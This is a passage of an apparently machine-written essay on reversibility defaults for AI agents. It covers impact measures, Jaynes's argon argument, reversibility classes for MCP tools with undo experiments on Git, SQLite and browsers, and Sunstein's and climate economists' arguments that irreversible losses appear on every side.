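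Armstrong answered that a randomly chosen set of goals may or may not include some that depend on the salts, and that a robot sometimes needs to kick the bucket. Another commenter, Michael Cohen, thought that random goals might do better than this suggests. If a mix is useful and hard to remake, losing it sets back many goals by the effort of remaking it, whether or not anyone cares about the salts themselves. Suppose one of ten goals in the set is running a factory, which is worth 10 with the right mix. If remaking the mix uses up 4 of that value, the agent can get only 6 from that goal after the kick, and the measure rises by $4/10 = 0.4$. The measure would rise less if the mix were easier to remake.

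This works for the industrial salts because they are useful for many goals. Because the husband's bath water has no use, it affects the measure only if the set includes the goal of keeping that very water. A set of random goals broad enough to include that one would also include goals of keeping every molecule of the pool where it is.

Both sides praised Krakovna's summary of the dispute. It said that Turner and Armstrong have nothing to disagree about if information about human preferences goes into choosing the goals. Otherwise, the penalty for kicking a treasured bucket isn't guaranteed to be larger than the penalty for kicking an ordinary one. Turner argued that there was a deeper disagreement about what such a measure has to achieve. Confusing two buckets may be a tolerable mistake if the purpose is to restrain an agent that might seize control of a power grid. But a reversibility default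 has to rank everyday actions like merging and moving records, and these often differ only in small losses that matter to somebody.

### Sameness by prediction and energy

Donald Hobson, also replying to Armstrong, tried to define sameness without reference to human values, starting instead from prediction. The total mass and average speed of the sand in a shaken box are more useful for predicting what it will do next than a hash of one atom's position. In a simple solar system, the total energy stays informative forever and the positions of the large bodies for a long time, but the velocities of a few specks of dust soon become useless.

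Hobson would compare states only on quantities that predict well. The robot gets an hour to act and another hour in which it could undo the action. The action is reversible if the robot could use the second hour to bring all these quantities close to the values they would have had if it had done nothing. Hobson also gave a simpler version, in which the robot must not knowingly affect large amounts of energy. It may shuffle a pack of cards that is already well shuffled, and it may ignore its chance effects on the weather. But it may not cause a hurricane by twitching its elbow if it has worked out how.

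This handles some cases that a direct comparison of the water would miss. Suppose one bucket will go into a swimming pool and an identical one into a nuclear reactor that explodes if the salts are slightly wrong. The robot can predict how the later effects will differ without knowing what people value.

Armstrong objected that people's idea of "similar enough" does not follow such physical measures. Tinted alcohol can replace the water if somebody just needs a liquid, but nothing can replace the husband's bath water for his widow. Her grief could be counted as a predictable consequence of the kick, but it involves very little energy, and she may never find out if the robot refills the bucket before she comes back. Nobody would then observe any difference, although she would have wanted the robot to leave the water alone.

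Energy is a poor guide in other cases too. A program uses almost no energy when it deletes the only copy of a customer's history. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) illustrates the opposite mistake with an example from Armstrong's later work. A machine calculates that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, and that the planets' orbits will be noticeably different in a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. A time limit like Hobson's would exclude the orbits, but it would also exclude harms that develop slowly. Hobson called the proposal a rough sketch and would not have been surprised to learn that something like it could work, or that it couldn't.

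A more exact version of sameness by prediction comes from Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*. They count two histories, $h$ and $h'$, as leading to the same state if and only if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows:

$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid h) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid h').$$

This way of dividing up histories makes the fewest distinctions of any that loses no predictive information. But "everything that follows" means the future values of certain variables, and Shalizi and Moore begin with variables that observers can measure and "which interest them". Predictive success alone can't determine which variables to use because, as they point out, one could put every possible state of the world into a single class and correctly predict that the world will stay in that class.

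Once somebody has chosen the variables, though, the method can identify other details that matter. If people care only about the water level, all equally full buckets are in the same state. If they care whether the factory's product passes inspection, buckets with different salts are in different states, even if nobody has ever thought of measuring salts. People have to specify that the product matters, and the method can then infer that the salts do too.

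### Mixing two gases

Physicists identify irreversible processes by an increase in entropy, a measurable quantity. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that whether a process increases entropy depends on how the experimenter describes the system. His argument suggests that even thermodynamics may not provide a same-state relation independent of human interests, although gases behave the same way whatever people want.

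*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) returns to a problem that J. Willard Gibbs discussed in the 1870s. A partition separates two equal volumes of gas at the same temperature and pressure. When the partition is removed, the gases mix. If the gases are different, however similar, the entropy rises by $nR \log 2$, where $n$ is the total amount in moles and $R$ is the gas constant. If both sides hold the same gas, the entropy does not rise.

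Jaynes writes that this sudden jump from $nR \log 2$ to zero is in "what you and I mean by the words" restore and reversible. With a single gas, the experimenter restores the original state by putting the partition back, because every property under observation is then the same as before. With two gases, each kind must also return to its own side, which requires some change elsewhere, such as lowering a weight. Neither case requires each molecule to return to where it was. Students and teachers still find Gibbs's problem troubling, and McGlynn (2025) credits Jaynes with a logically consistent answer.

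Jaynes then supposes that argon is really two gases, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in an element nobody has discovered yet. Physicists today say that mixing two samples of argon leaves the entropy unchanged, and this gives correct predictions for every experiment they can do. After the discovery, they can make a piston from the new element that lets A2 through but blocks A1, and draw work from the pressure of A1 as it expands. With a second such element that blocks only A2, they can get the full work the theory predicts, $nRT \log 2$ at temperature $T$, or about 1,700 joules for one mole at room temperature. They now say that the entropy rises when A1 and A2 mix freely, although each atom may follow the same path it would have followed before the discovery.

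Two observers watching the same gas can therefore disagree about which process is irreversible. When A1 and A2 mix freely, an observer who doesn't know that they differ sees no change, so there is nothing to reverse. An informed observer sees that a chance to do work has been permanently lost. If the gases are mixed using the pistons, the informed observer calls the process reversible, because pushing the pistons back separates the gases again. The uninformed observer sees heat turn entirely into work, which seems to break the second law of thermodynamics. A third observer, who knows that A2 is itself a mixture, might disagree with both.

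*Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (Jaynes, 1965) gives a real example, a crystal of Rochelle salt. Physicists can experiment on it using temperature and pressure as the variables, or using temperature, strain and electric polarisation. The crystal has a different entropy function for each set of variables, so it is meaningless to ask for its entropy before choosing them.

Jaynes's argument only partly supports Armstrong. The distinction between the two kinds of argon depends on what an experimenter can measure and control, and someone with no interest in the difference could still use it to run an engine. Interests affect the choice of variables. Jaynes points out that physicists who know about the new elements can keep using the old description, which will still correctly predict any experiment that does not involve the pistons. Shalizi and Moore object that entropy cannot be purely personal,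 because somebody's ignorance does not make an ice cube melt. This objection is weaker against the argon example, where a change of description comes with a new ability to extract work.

Some thermodynamic limits do not depend on the description. *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility* (Wallace, 2023) separates two claims that are both called the second law. The claim that entropy never decreases depends on which fine details are ignored, and an agent with finer control can violate it. For example, somebody who can tell two isotopes of chlorine apart may seem to cool the gases by a miracle to somebody who can't. An agent that could control every particle could reverse every permitted operation, so nothing would be irreversible for it. In principle, it could return each molecule to Armstrong's bucket.

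The other claim applies even to that agent. Nobody can keep extracting energy indefinitely from a single body at one temperature, or keep moving heat from a colder body to a hotter one without using energy. Wallace derives these limits from the fact that the basic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same one. People therefore cannot power the electricity grid from the warmth of the air around them, however they choose to describe that air.

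An agent can use such limits to reject some return plans in every plausible model, including any plan that needs a perpetual motion machine. The limits also set the minimum work needed to separate the two kinds of argon again. They don't determine whether the difference is worth restoring, so a same-state relation has to specify that.

### How much people have to supply

A same-state relation that doesn't depend on values is easy to write down, but it may not be useful. An agent that required every particle to be back in place could never call anything reversible, and one that compared only amounts of energy would miss cases like the bath water and the deleted customer history. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna said that a measure of side effects probably cannot be both useful and independent of values, and credited the point to Rohin Shah. The arguments about prediction and physics support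 the same conclusion for reversibility.

The agent may still need to know much less than everything people want. Someone has to specify which outcomes matter, but the agent can then predict which details those outcomes depend on, and how hard those details are to restore is a matter of fact. Krakovna was unsure whether learning this much would be easier than learning human values in general, but thought that people might find a separate penalty for side effects easier to inspect.

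People who disagree about values may also agree about which changes are large. Naiff and Goel remark that Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a momentous event. Where people do differ, Naiff and Goel suggest counting an action as having a high impact if it has one for anybody, so that for two people A and B

$$d_{A,B} = \max(d_A, d_B).$$

This is a unanimity rule over people rather than over models. It partly avoids Armstrong's objection because it covers only preferences people actually have. The widow's concern is enough to protect her bucket, but the robot may kick a bucket nobody cares about. For a company's customer records, the relevant people might be a few dozen staff. If an agent's actions affect millions, somebody will care about almost any change, and the rule will again forbid too much. Naiff and Goel accept that overestimating impact makes an agent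 less useful. Overestimating it can also do harm if there is a fire on the far side of the pool, so the agent still has to weigh the loss against the task.

If what people value decides which states count as the same, an agent can treat uncertainty about whether two states are the same as uncertainty about what those people value. The robot can assign a probability to whether the bucket's owner cares about the salts, even if there is no fact about whether the salts matter in themselves. With the earlier figures, the penalty for a kick is zero if the owner is indifferent and $10 \times 1/3$ points if the owner cares and nobody can remake the mix. The robot should therefore give up its 2-point short cut if it thinks the chance that the owner cares is above 0.6, and it would do better to ask if its estimate is close to 0.6.

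The owner's answer may not stay correct. Naiff and Goel note that what a person considers a large change can shift with their picture of the world, as when someone loses their faith and no longer thinks private blasphemy matters. In the argon example the shift goes the other way, and a difference nobody had a use for becomes worth 1,700 joules a mole. A company's staff could truthfully say today that they never use the record numbers, then next year install a program that looks customers up by number. A return plan that satisfied everybody at the time of the merge would not bring the numbers back, but an untouched copy of the old database would still contain them.

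## Building and declaring the means of recovery in advance

If the company copies the old database before the agent acts and leaves the copy untouched, the agent can undo either the move or the merge by restoring the copy. This recovers the fields the new store dropped, the pairs of records the agent merged and the record numbers the merge destroyed. If the copy has a 99 per cent chance of being complete and readable, and nobody changes the records in the meantime, the chance of undoing either action is 0.99 in all three models. The models still disagree about what the new store does to the records, but this no longer affects which action is more reversible.

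An agent that saves the prior state can also undo any overwrite the same way, by writing back the saved value. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards the settings contain only the 60, so the program has to record the 30 in advance. It also has to record whether the setting existed, because if it did not, undoing the change means deleting the setting.

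People can treat disagreement about reversibility as an engineering problem. Before acting, they save the prior state, write down the recovery procedure and test it, instead of estimating whether they could undo the action.

### Five classes and three conditions

Waghmare and Sufi propose a standard vocabulary for such declarations. Their registry covers 536 tools from 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI agents to outside programs. Each tool has one of five classes and a written reason for that classification.

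| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step, at a limited cost, to a state people accept | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
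| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation exists | Never act on its own |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. The full prior state must be on record, in a version history or a copy made beforehand. The actor must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The copy of the customer database meets the first condition. If only an administrator can restore it, the second condition fails, and the action belongs in R3. If customers have already received bills based on the changed records, the third condition fails, and no backup can fix that. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise notes that reverting a local file does not retract a release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that somebody has copied.

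A company can move an action into R1 by arranging a backup. It must declare what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep it. The software then requires confirmation of the copy before each call, and if the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. A copy of a private file cannot justify a lower class for a payment or a message to outsiders. The software does not make the backup or look for effects that the declaration leaves out. As a precaution, it classes calls it does not recognise as R4.

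### Where the labels disagree

Many tools already come with another kind of label. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes four such labels, yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. Agents' software should assume the worst about a tool without hints and distrust hints from an unknown server, since the server could mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway.

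Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that deal with outside systems became R4. Of the rest, destructive tools became R3 and the others R1. They found usable hints for 481 tools, and the resulting class matched the registry's for 363 of them. It was higher than the registry's for 85 tools and lower for 33.

Some of this difference is unavoidable, because no combination of hints corresponds to R2, the level for actions with a known remedy at a limited cost. All 13 comparable R2 tools therefore differed. Other differences would change what an agent does. If an agent asks for approval from R2 upwards, there are 20 tools it would use without asking under the hints but would ask about under the registry. The hints mark ten of those as read-only, while the registry classes them as irreversible. There are also 41 tools the agent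 would ask about under the hints but not under the registry.

Sufi then reviewed 150 tools from all five classes, with an AI system proposing most of the ratings. Sufi rated 148 and left two open for lack of evidence. Of the 148, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower.

| Registry class | Tools rated | Same | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
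| R2 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools at the two ends of the scale but for only 17 of the 80 in between. The registry lists 31 tools as restorable, and the review left one of them in that class. This matters because an agent that defaults to reversible actions would turn to the restorable tools first when it has to change something.

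Waghmare and Sufi trace the differences to several assumptions. One is whether outside observation counts. The registry classifies a change by whether the agent can restore the data, even if the change also sends somebody an automatic notification, while a reviewer who counts every possible notification has to choose a higher class. Another is who can carry out the recovery. A third is whether to allow for failures, since the registry's classes describe a call that succeeds as requested. In world-model terms, the reviewer and the registry can disagree about which differences matter, which return plans are available and which outcomes the model includes.

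They do not treat 75 out of 148 as a measure of accuracy, because neither side of the comparison is known to be correct. The registry is a draft written with AI assistance. The reviewer was one of its two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after seeing the AI's proposals. At least one proposal wrongly rated a browser search tool as having no effect, though the tool can write its results to a file. The figure also depends on the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool, though these make up only 9 per cent of the registry. If weighted by the registry's mix of classes, the same ratings would match about 74 per cent of the time.

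### What happened when they tried to undo things

Carrying out a recovery procedure and checking the result can settle some of these disagreements. Waghmare and Sufi did this with text files, databases, version histories and browser tabs. They chose cases to test particular claims, so the results do not show how often recovery works in general.

In the file experiment, an agent edited a text file after saving a copy. In some runs, a colleague then edited the file too. The experiment compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit, each on four versions of the file with different characters and line endings. The results were the same for all four versions.

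| After the agent's edit | Put the whole copy back | Put it back only if nobody has edited since | Remove only the agent's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Stops and leaves the file alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

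Restoring the whole copy always returned the file to its starting state, so it would score 1 for the chance of getting back. But it also erased any work the colleague had done. When other people are working on the same thing, restoring the exact starting state can be the wrong goal.

One alternative is to aim for the state the file would be in if the agent had done nothing, the baseline that Krakovna and colleagues used for the sushi on the conveyor belt. Removing only the agent's edit achieves this when the edits are in separate paragraphs. But the baseline failed in a test with SQLite, where the agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the agent then undid its action by deleting the table. This returned the database to its starting state but also deleted the colleague's row. Comparing the result with the starting state doesn't reveal the loss, and neither does comparing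 it with the baseline, because there would have been no table or row if the agent had done nothing. A check that blocked deletion of the table once somebody had used it did prevent the loss.

SQLite also has a rollback command, but it couldn't undo the agent's changes because the tool that changes data commits each change before it returns. Recovery worked if the agent had saved the old value and wrote it back only where the row still contained the agent's own change. If a colleague had changed the same row since, the colleague's value stayed in place.

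Git, the program many developers use to keep successive versions of their files, gave a clearer example of a documented undo that fails. A commit records a new version, and a "soft reset" steps the history back by one version without touching the files. The registry put commits in R1 because of this procedure, which worked for ordinary commits. But when a developer was in the middle of a merge, which joins two lines of work, the reset left the history and files as they had been before the commit but did not restore Git's markers for the unfinished merge. Without those markers, Git records the next commit as an ordinary version instead of one that joins the two lines.

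The soft reset also went wrong when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's. Going back one version removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file survived on disk. The agent's procedure, "go back one version", had been correct when the agent acted.

Waghmare and Sufi had to decide beforehand what to compare. They counted the merge markers as part of Git's state, but not its timestamps or its internal log of past positions. If they had left the markers out, the reset would have passed, so even a test of recovery requires deciding which differences matter to people.

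The browser experiment tested whether a person could recover a draft after an agent closed the tab. These were the results of reopening the closed tab:

| Draft | Chromium and Firefox | Safari |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Recovered | Lost |
| Plain text box, page saves every edit | Recovered | Recovered |
| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | Recovered | First edit only |
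| Rich text editor, nothing saved | Lost | Lost |

Typing the page's address into a new tab instead recovered the full draft only if the page had saved every edit. The browsers ran with different settings and methods of control, so the differences may not come from the browsers themselves. Still, the reversibility of "close the tab" varies. The registry puts it in R3 and the review put closing the whole browser in R4, but either label may be too cautious for a page that saves every edit.

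A saved state may also be the wrong one to return to. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent that saves an approved version of a document and later saves an experimental version that fails a required check. If something then goes wrong, restoring the latest copy works as designed but brings back the rejected version. The agent might then repair it, and the finished document would not show the mistake. Zhang and Liu therefore propose that the system choose a saved state and a next step together, and stop if it can justify neither. The next step matters because repeating a call that may already have worked could place an order twice. In the experiments, Zhang and Liu gave the system the rules for which states were acceptable, so it did not have to work them out.

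### Planning with labels

An agent can use the labels on actions to plan. Zhai and colleagues apply this to users who change their minds while an agent is working. They sort actions into four classes: those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for, and those that are irreversible. They prove that if an action conflicts with the new request, undoing it adds no overhead if it left the world unchanged, and usually little if it has an exact inverse. Compensation always adds some overhead. If the conflicting action is irreversible, the agent cannot satisfy the new request in full.

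The method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the request and has no exact inverse. It goes back to just before that action, compensates for what it has to and plans the rest again. In one run, an agent had already sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept its eight earlier steps of searches and drafts, compensated for the proposal and continued from there. In the main experiment, the method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for starting over. The results were about equally good, at 3.07 for the method and 3.17 for starting over on a five-point scale.

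The proof follows directly from the definitions of the classes, so it is only as reliable as the labels. Zhai and colleagues used simulated tools whose labels they had set themselves. With real tools, an agent that labelled every Git commit as exactly reversible would not predict the loss of the merge markers. Zhai and colleagues also give practical advice that doesn't depend on the proof. They recommend adding cancellation functions to tools, designing actions to be reversible and leaving irreversible steps until last. A provider can also allow time for recovery by delaying deletions, as one did after an incident.

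Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, derive reversibility from relations between tools instead of labelling each tool directly. An expert writes an ontology, a structured list that records which tool undoes which, under what conditions and at what loss. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches this list for a sequence of steps $\pi$ that would undo the change. An exact inverse scores $w$, the expert's confidence in the entry. A step that only compensates scores $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ measures what the agent cannot get back, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step,

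$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u),$$

and POLAR blocks the action if this is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, for instance, a cancellation that loses a tenth of the value scores 0.81 and passes, while one that loses a fifth scores 0.72 and does not.

A sequence of ten steps that each score 0.81 also scores 0.81, so the score is not the sequence's chance of success. If each step independently had an 81 per cent chance of working, all ten would work only 12 per cent of the time. The expert also has to decide what counts as the same state. Cancelling a flight and booking it again produces a new reservation number, so Kang and colleagues count this as compensation rather than an exact inverse. Someone who didn't care about the number could reasonably disagree, as with the customer records.

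POLAR was tested with six AI models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a phone company. Task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. With the retailer, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers can have good reasons to request. The gains for the airline may not come from reasoning about reversibility. A version with so few relations that it blocked nearly every change raised one model's score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080.

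Kang and colleagues call the undo sequence a hypothesis, and POLAR never carries it out. If the expert records a way to undo an action but forgets an irreversible side effect, POLAR may approve the action. This is another case of hidden irreversibility, but here the loss is missing from the ontology instead of from a learned model.

### Testing the declaration

Any declaration that an action is restorable is a claim made inside a world model, so it can share that model's errors. The registry's entry for Git commits relied on a model that left out unfinished merges. A backup contains only what somebody thought to save, and an agent needs a model to judge whether any outsider has seen a change. If every plausible model omits a loss, whoever writes the declaration will probably omit it too. The Model Context Protocol project draws a related distinction between hints and contracts. If a label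 is useful only when it is true, its designers should enforce the property it describes by other means, such as access controls.

The reply is that people can test a declaration before they need it. A declaration that names the affected data, the saved copy, the procedure and the conditions gives them far more to check than a statement that the action has a 90 per cent chance of being reversible. Waghmare and Sufi argue that declarations should be falsifiable in this way. They count the failed Git reset as a useful result because it reveals a missing condition, and the registry can now specify that the procedure does not work during a merge.

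Sah and colleagues automate such tests for AI agents that modify their own settings and tools. Their program makes each change in many starting states, undoes it and compares the result with the original state. Of 478 changes that improved the agent's abilities, 197 failed this test. The agent often lacked adequate means of recovery. With the original set of undo commands, even a reference program that could see the correct answers repaired only 48 of the 197. After the researchers added commands for files, the order of processing steps and the like, an AI model repaired 180.

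The program compares the state before and after each change and follows the execution, rather than relying on the agent's own list of what it changed. When the researchers deliberately left effects out of 300 declarations, it detected the omission every time, and it raised no false alarms on 300 complete declarations. It can therefore detect an undeclared effect if that effect falls within the state it compares. The program does not cover outside services, and irreversible effects still need compensation.

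More tests make the result more reliable but also more restrictive. Sah and colleagues raised the number of test states from 2 to 20 in a further 300 tasks. The share of false passes, where a recovery passed these tests but failed on hidden ones, fell from 16.8 per cent to zero. The share of successful repairs also fell, from 49.7 to 35.0 per cent. Some risk remains even when no failures are observed, since a recovery that fails in one state out of a hundred has an 82 per cent chance of passing 20 independent tests.

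Where both were possible, restoring plain copies worked more often than these generated procedures. When later changes affected other parts of the system, restoring a copy of only the part that needed recovery worked in all 300 tasks, while the procedures worked in 243. When later changes affected that same part, copies worked in only 159 tasks and the procedures in 131.

Recovery is harder to test in ordinary applications, where an agent has to work through the screen. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows the user in advance which steps a rollback can't restore, and has a separate AI checker inspect fresh screens afterwards. The system restored the earlier state in 4 of 6 trials. Two other agents without a rollback function never did so in a combined 8 trials. There were too few trials to give a reliable success rate, but they show that a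 rollback that a system offers can fail.

The company could copy a thousand customer records, move the copies to the new store and back, and then compare every field with the original instead of only counting the records. This would reveal the dropped fields if any of the thousand records had used them, even if nobody had suspected the store might drop anything. It would not detect effects outside the database, such as a partner's program that had already read the altered records and acted on them.

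## Rejecting the default because every option closes something off

Each night the company spends copying and testing its database, it sends out another batch of double bills. It can refund the money, but some customers may leave for good. A critic of the reversibility default can argue more generally that if every option, including the careful ones, permanently closes something off, telling an agent to choose the reversible option gives it no guidance.

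The critic argues that "irreversible" has several meanings, and that whether an action counts as irreversible can depend on which one an agent uses. The critic also argues that, whichever meaning the agent uses, it will often find that more than one option leads to permanent losses.

### Several meanings of "irreversible"

In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson examines how writers on sustainable development and the precautionary principle use the word "irreversible". The precautionary principle is, roughly, the rule that governments should guard against a threatened harm before they have proof of it. Manson distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and identifies what each applies to and whether it is "purely descriptive or partially evaluative".

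An ordinary action can be irreversible in one of these senses and reversible in another. A physicist would call burning a litre of petrol irreversible, although the driver can buy another litre. A dentist would call pulling a tooth irreversible. An economist would call an investment irreversible if the buyer cannot recover its cost, so buying office computers is at least partly irreversible, because they resell for much less than they cost new.

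Suppose a patient with crowded teeth can have one pulled for \$200 or buy a \$3,000 brace that fits nobody else. The brace is more reversible medically, because the patient can stop wearing it and keep the tooth, but pulling the tooth is more reversible economically, because it commits less money. An instruction to choose the more reversible treatment does not specify which kind of reversibility to use.

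Scientists often leave the meaning of "irreversible" open. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 91 articles in which one of these concepts plays a substantial part and found that about three quarters gave no definition. Some articles call a change irreversible if no return is possible at all, as with extinction, while others mean only that there is no return within a period that matters to people. Buhr and colleagues conclude that "irreversible" has become a "thick" concept in this field, one that both describes and evaluates a change.

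Even explicit definitions can conflict. Buhr and colleagues reprint two from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In the fifth assessment report, a change is irreversible if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the change took. In the sixth, it is irreversible if recovery takes substantially longer than the period of interest. Suppose a forest dies back in 10 years and regrows in 80, an ice sheet melts over 3,000 years and regrows over the same time, and the period of interest is 200 years. Only the loss of the forest is irreversible under the fifth report's definition, and only the loss of the ice sheet is irreversible under the sixth's.

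### Permanent losses on every side

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that time runs only one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, that working time is gone forever. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, nobody will ever have the oil during those years. Sunstein writes that "any act is irreversible by definition" if it is described narrowly enough.

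Sunstein's more serious argument is that precautions against one permanent harm often cause another: "We are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility." If a country burns less coal to protect the climate, it may rely more on nuclear power, which carries permanent risks of its own. It will also spend money it cannot recover on new equipment.

American courts have faced the same conflict. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental harm was irreparable and stop projects on that ground, unless stopping the project would itself do irreparable harm. For example, a ban on using a logging road might prevent crews from removing diseased trees, and the infection could then spread through the national forests.

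Strong forms of the precautionary principle require regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, concludes that such a principle ends up "forbidding inaction, stringent regulation, and everything in between", since every available step may create some risk. This objection does not apply to weaker versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration only says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, and Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls that kind of claim sensible.

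The unanimity rule could also forbid every action, but that happened because the models disagreed and each action failed in a different one. Sunstein's problem can arise even if everyone accepts the same model, because every option in that model may lead to a permanent loss.

### Which stock a climate model treats as permanent

Economists have studied this conflict formally for greenhouse gases. Both the gas in the air and the equipment for cutting emissions build up over time. If the gas stays in the air permanently, the government has a reason to cut emissions early, but if it can't recover what it spends on the equipment, it has a reason to wait until it knows whether it needs the equipment.

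Suppose a government can buy equipment for 10 now, or wait one period and learn whether warming will be severe, which has probability $p$. If it waits and the news is bad, it buys the equipment then, and it also suffers a loss $D$ from the gas emitted in the meantime. If it buys now and warming turns out to be mild, it sells the equipment and loses $K$, the part of the price it cannot recover. Buying now has the lower expected cost if

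$$(1-p)K < pD.$$

The left side is the money the government expects to waste by acting early, and the right side is the lasting damage it expects from waiting. With $p = 0.4$, three world models give these expected costs:

| World model | Cut emissions now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gas stays ($D=12$), equipment resells well ($K=2$) | 5.2 | 8.8 |
| Gas clears ($D=1$), equipment has no resale value ($K=10$) | 10 | 4.4 |
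| Gas stays ($D=12$), equipment has no resale value ($K=10$) | 10 | 8.8 |

Acting is better under the first model, and waiting is better under the second. Under the third, both choices risk a permanent loss, so the decision depends on how large and how likely each loss is. Waiting has the lower expected loss at $p = 0.4$, but acting does once $p$ exceeds about 0.45.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, derives theoretical results on this tension. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, explain that the overall effect in Kolstad's two-period model depends on several quantities, including how fast the gas decays and the equipment wears out, so a general conclusion is hard to draw.

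In Kolstad's model, the gas is permanent in the sense that emissions cannot fall below zero, so a future government can stop adding gas but cannot remove any. This limit affects today's decision only if a future government might want to remove gas. Suppose the air holds 100 units of gas and 10 decay before the next decision. A government that then wants 95 units can emit 5, but one that wants 80 can get no lower than 90. In Kolstad's simulations, the limit never constrained emissions, and uncertainty and irreversibility together favoured weaker pollution control. *Option values and the timing of climate policy* likewise finds that the permanence of climate change adds value to early action only if there is some chance of reaching the limit. Two models can therefore include the same long-lived gas but differ on whether its permanence affects today's decision. They could also differ on whether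 the limit exists, if one of them allows for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air.

Modellers face a similar choice about pollution-control equipment. Kolstad treats it as long-lasting, so it holds down firms' emissions for years after they install it. Robert Pindyck and others treat the spending as permanent, because a coal plant cannot remove a scrubber and sell it without a substantial loss. Pommeret and Prieur take the second approach because a firm with the equipment could still raise its emissions by producing more.

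Even if greenhouse gas stays in the atmosphere permanently, and even ignoring the risk of wasted equipment, cutting emissions early is not necessarily justified. Several economists had argued that the prospect of better information about climate damage was a reason to cut emissions more now. In 1980 Larry Epstein had found sufficient conditions for the prospect of learning to favour the more reversible choice, and others for it to favour the less reversible one. Ulph and Ulph (1997) show in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither set of conditions, so Epstein's analysis cannot settle whether the prospect of learning favours cutting more or less now. They then added learning and irreversibility to an existing numerical model. For most of the values they tried, a government that expected better information should cut emissions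 less now than one that did not. One possible reason is that a government expecting news can plan to cut more later if the news is bad.

At the time, Times Higher Education reported that this work showed cutting emissions would be economically damaging. But the comparison only concerns how much the prospect of learning changes the best cut, and the best cut could still be large.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher later argued, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*, that both the case for the less permanent choice and Epstein's theorem apply more widely than economists had recognised. Pommeret and Prieur modelled irreversible pollution and irreversible spending together. In their calibrated model, the best level of pollution is lower than it would be without any irreversibility, so a government that ignores both kinds may allow too much pollution. But at the lowest abatement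 cost they considered, the best level is higher than without irreversibility. The economists in this debate agree that some things are permanent but reach opposite conclusions about which choice is cautious.

### A tipped glass and a shattered one

The claim that every action is irreversible doesn't help an agent choose between actions, because it applies to all of them equally. If somebody knocks over a glass of water, or drops the glass and shatters it, the exact earlier state never returns. But the first glass can be stood up and refilled in a moment, while replacing the second takes a furnace or a trip to the shop. Armstrong's remark that nearly all actions are strictly irreversible is compatible with this difference. To compare actions, an agent needs another standard, and the effort needed for repair is an obvious candidate.

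Sunstein accepts this. People can often return developed land to its original state at considerable expense, so Sunstein would ask how much a reversal costs rather than whether it is possible. The tennis example does not undermine such comparisons. The afternoon will pass whether Jones plays or works, so its passing is no reason to prefer one to the other. The two options differ in the value of what Jones gives up, which is an ordinary loss.

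Permanence is also harmless if nobody will want to go back. Few patients would choose a vaccine that wears off after a year over one that protects for life just because its effects are less permanent. Sunstein says that a permanent change calls for special precautions only if it is for the worse and large enough to matter. Losing a wisdom tooth or a tiny forest with no wildlife does not qualify.

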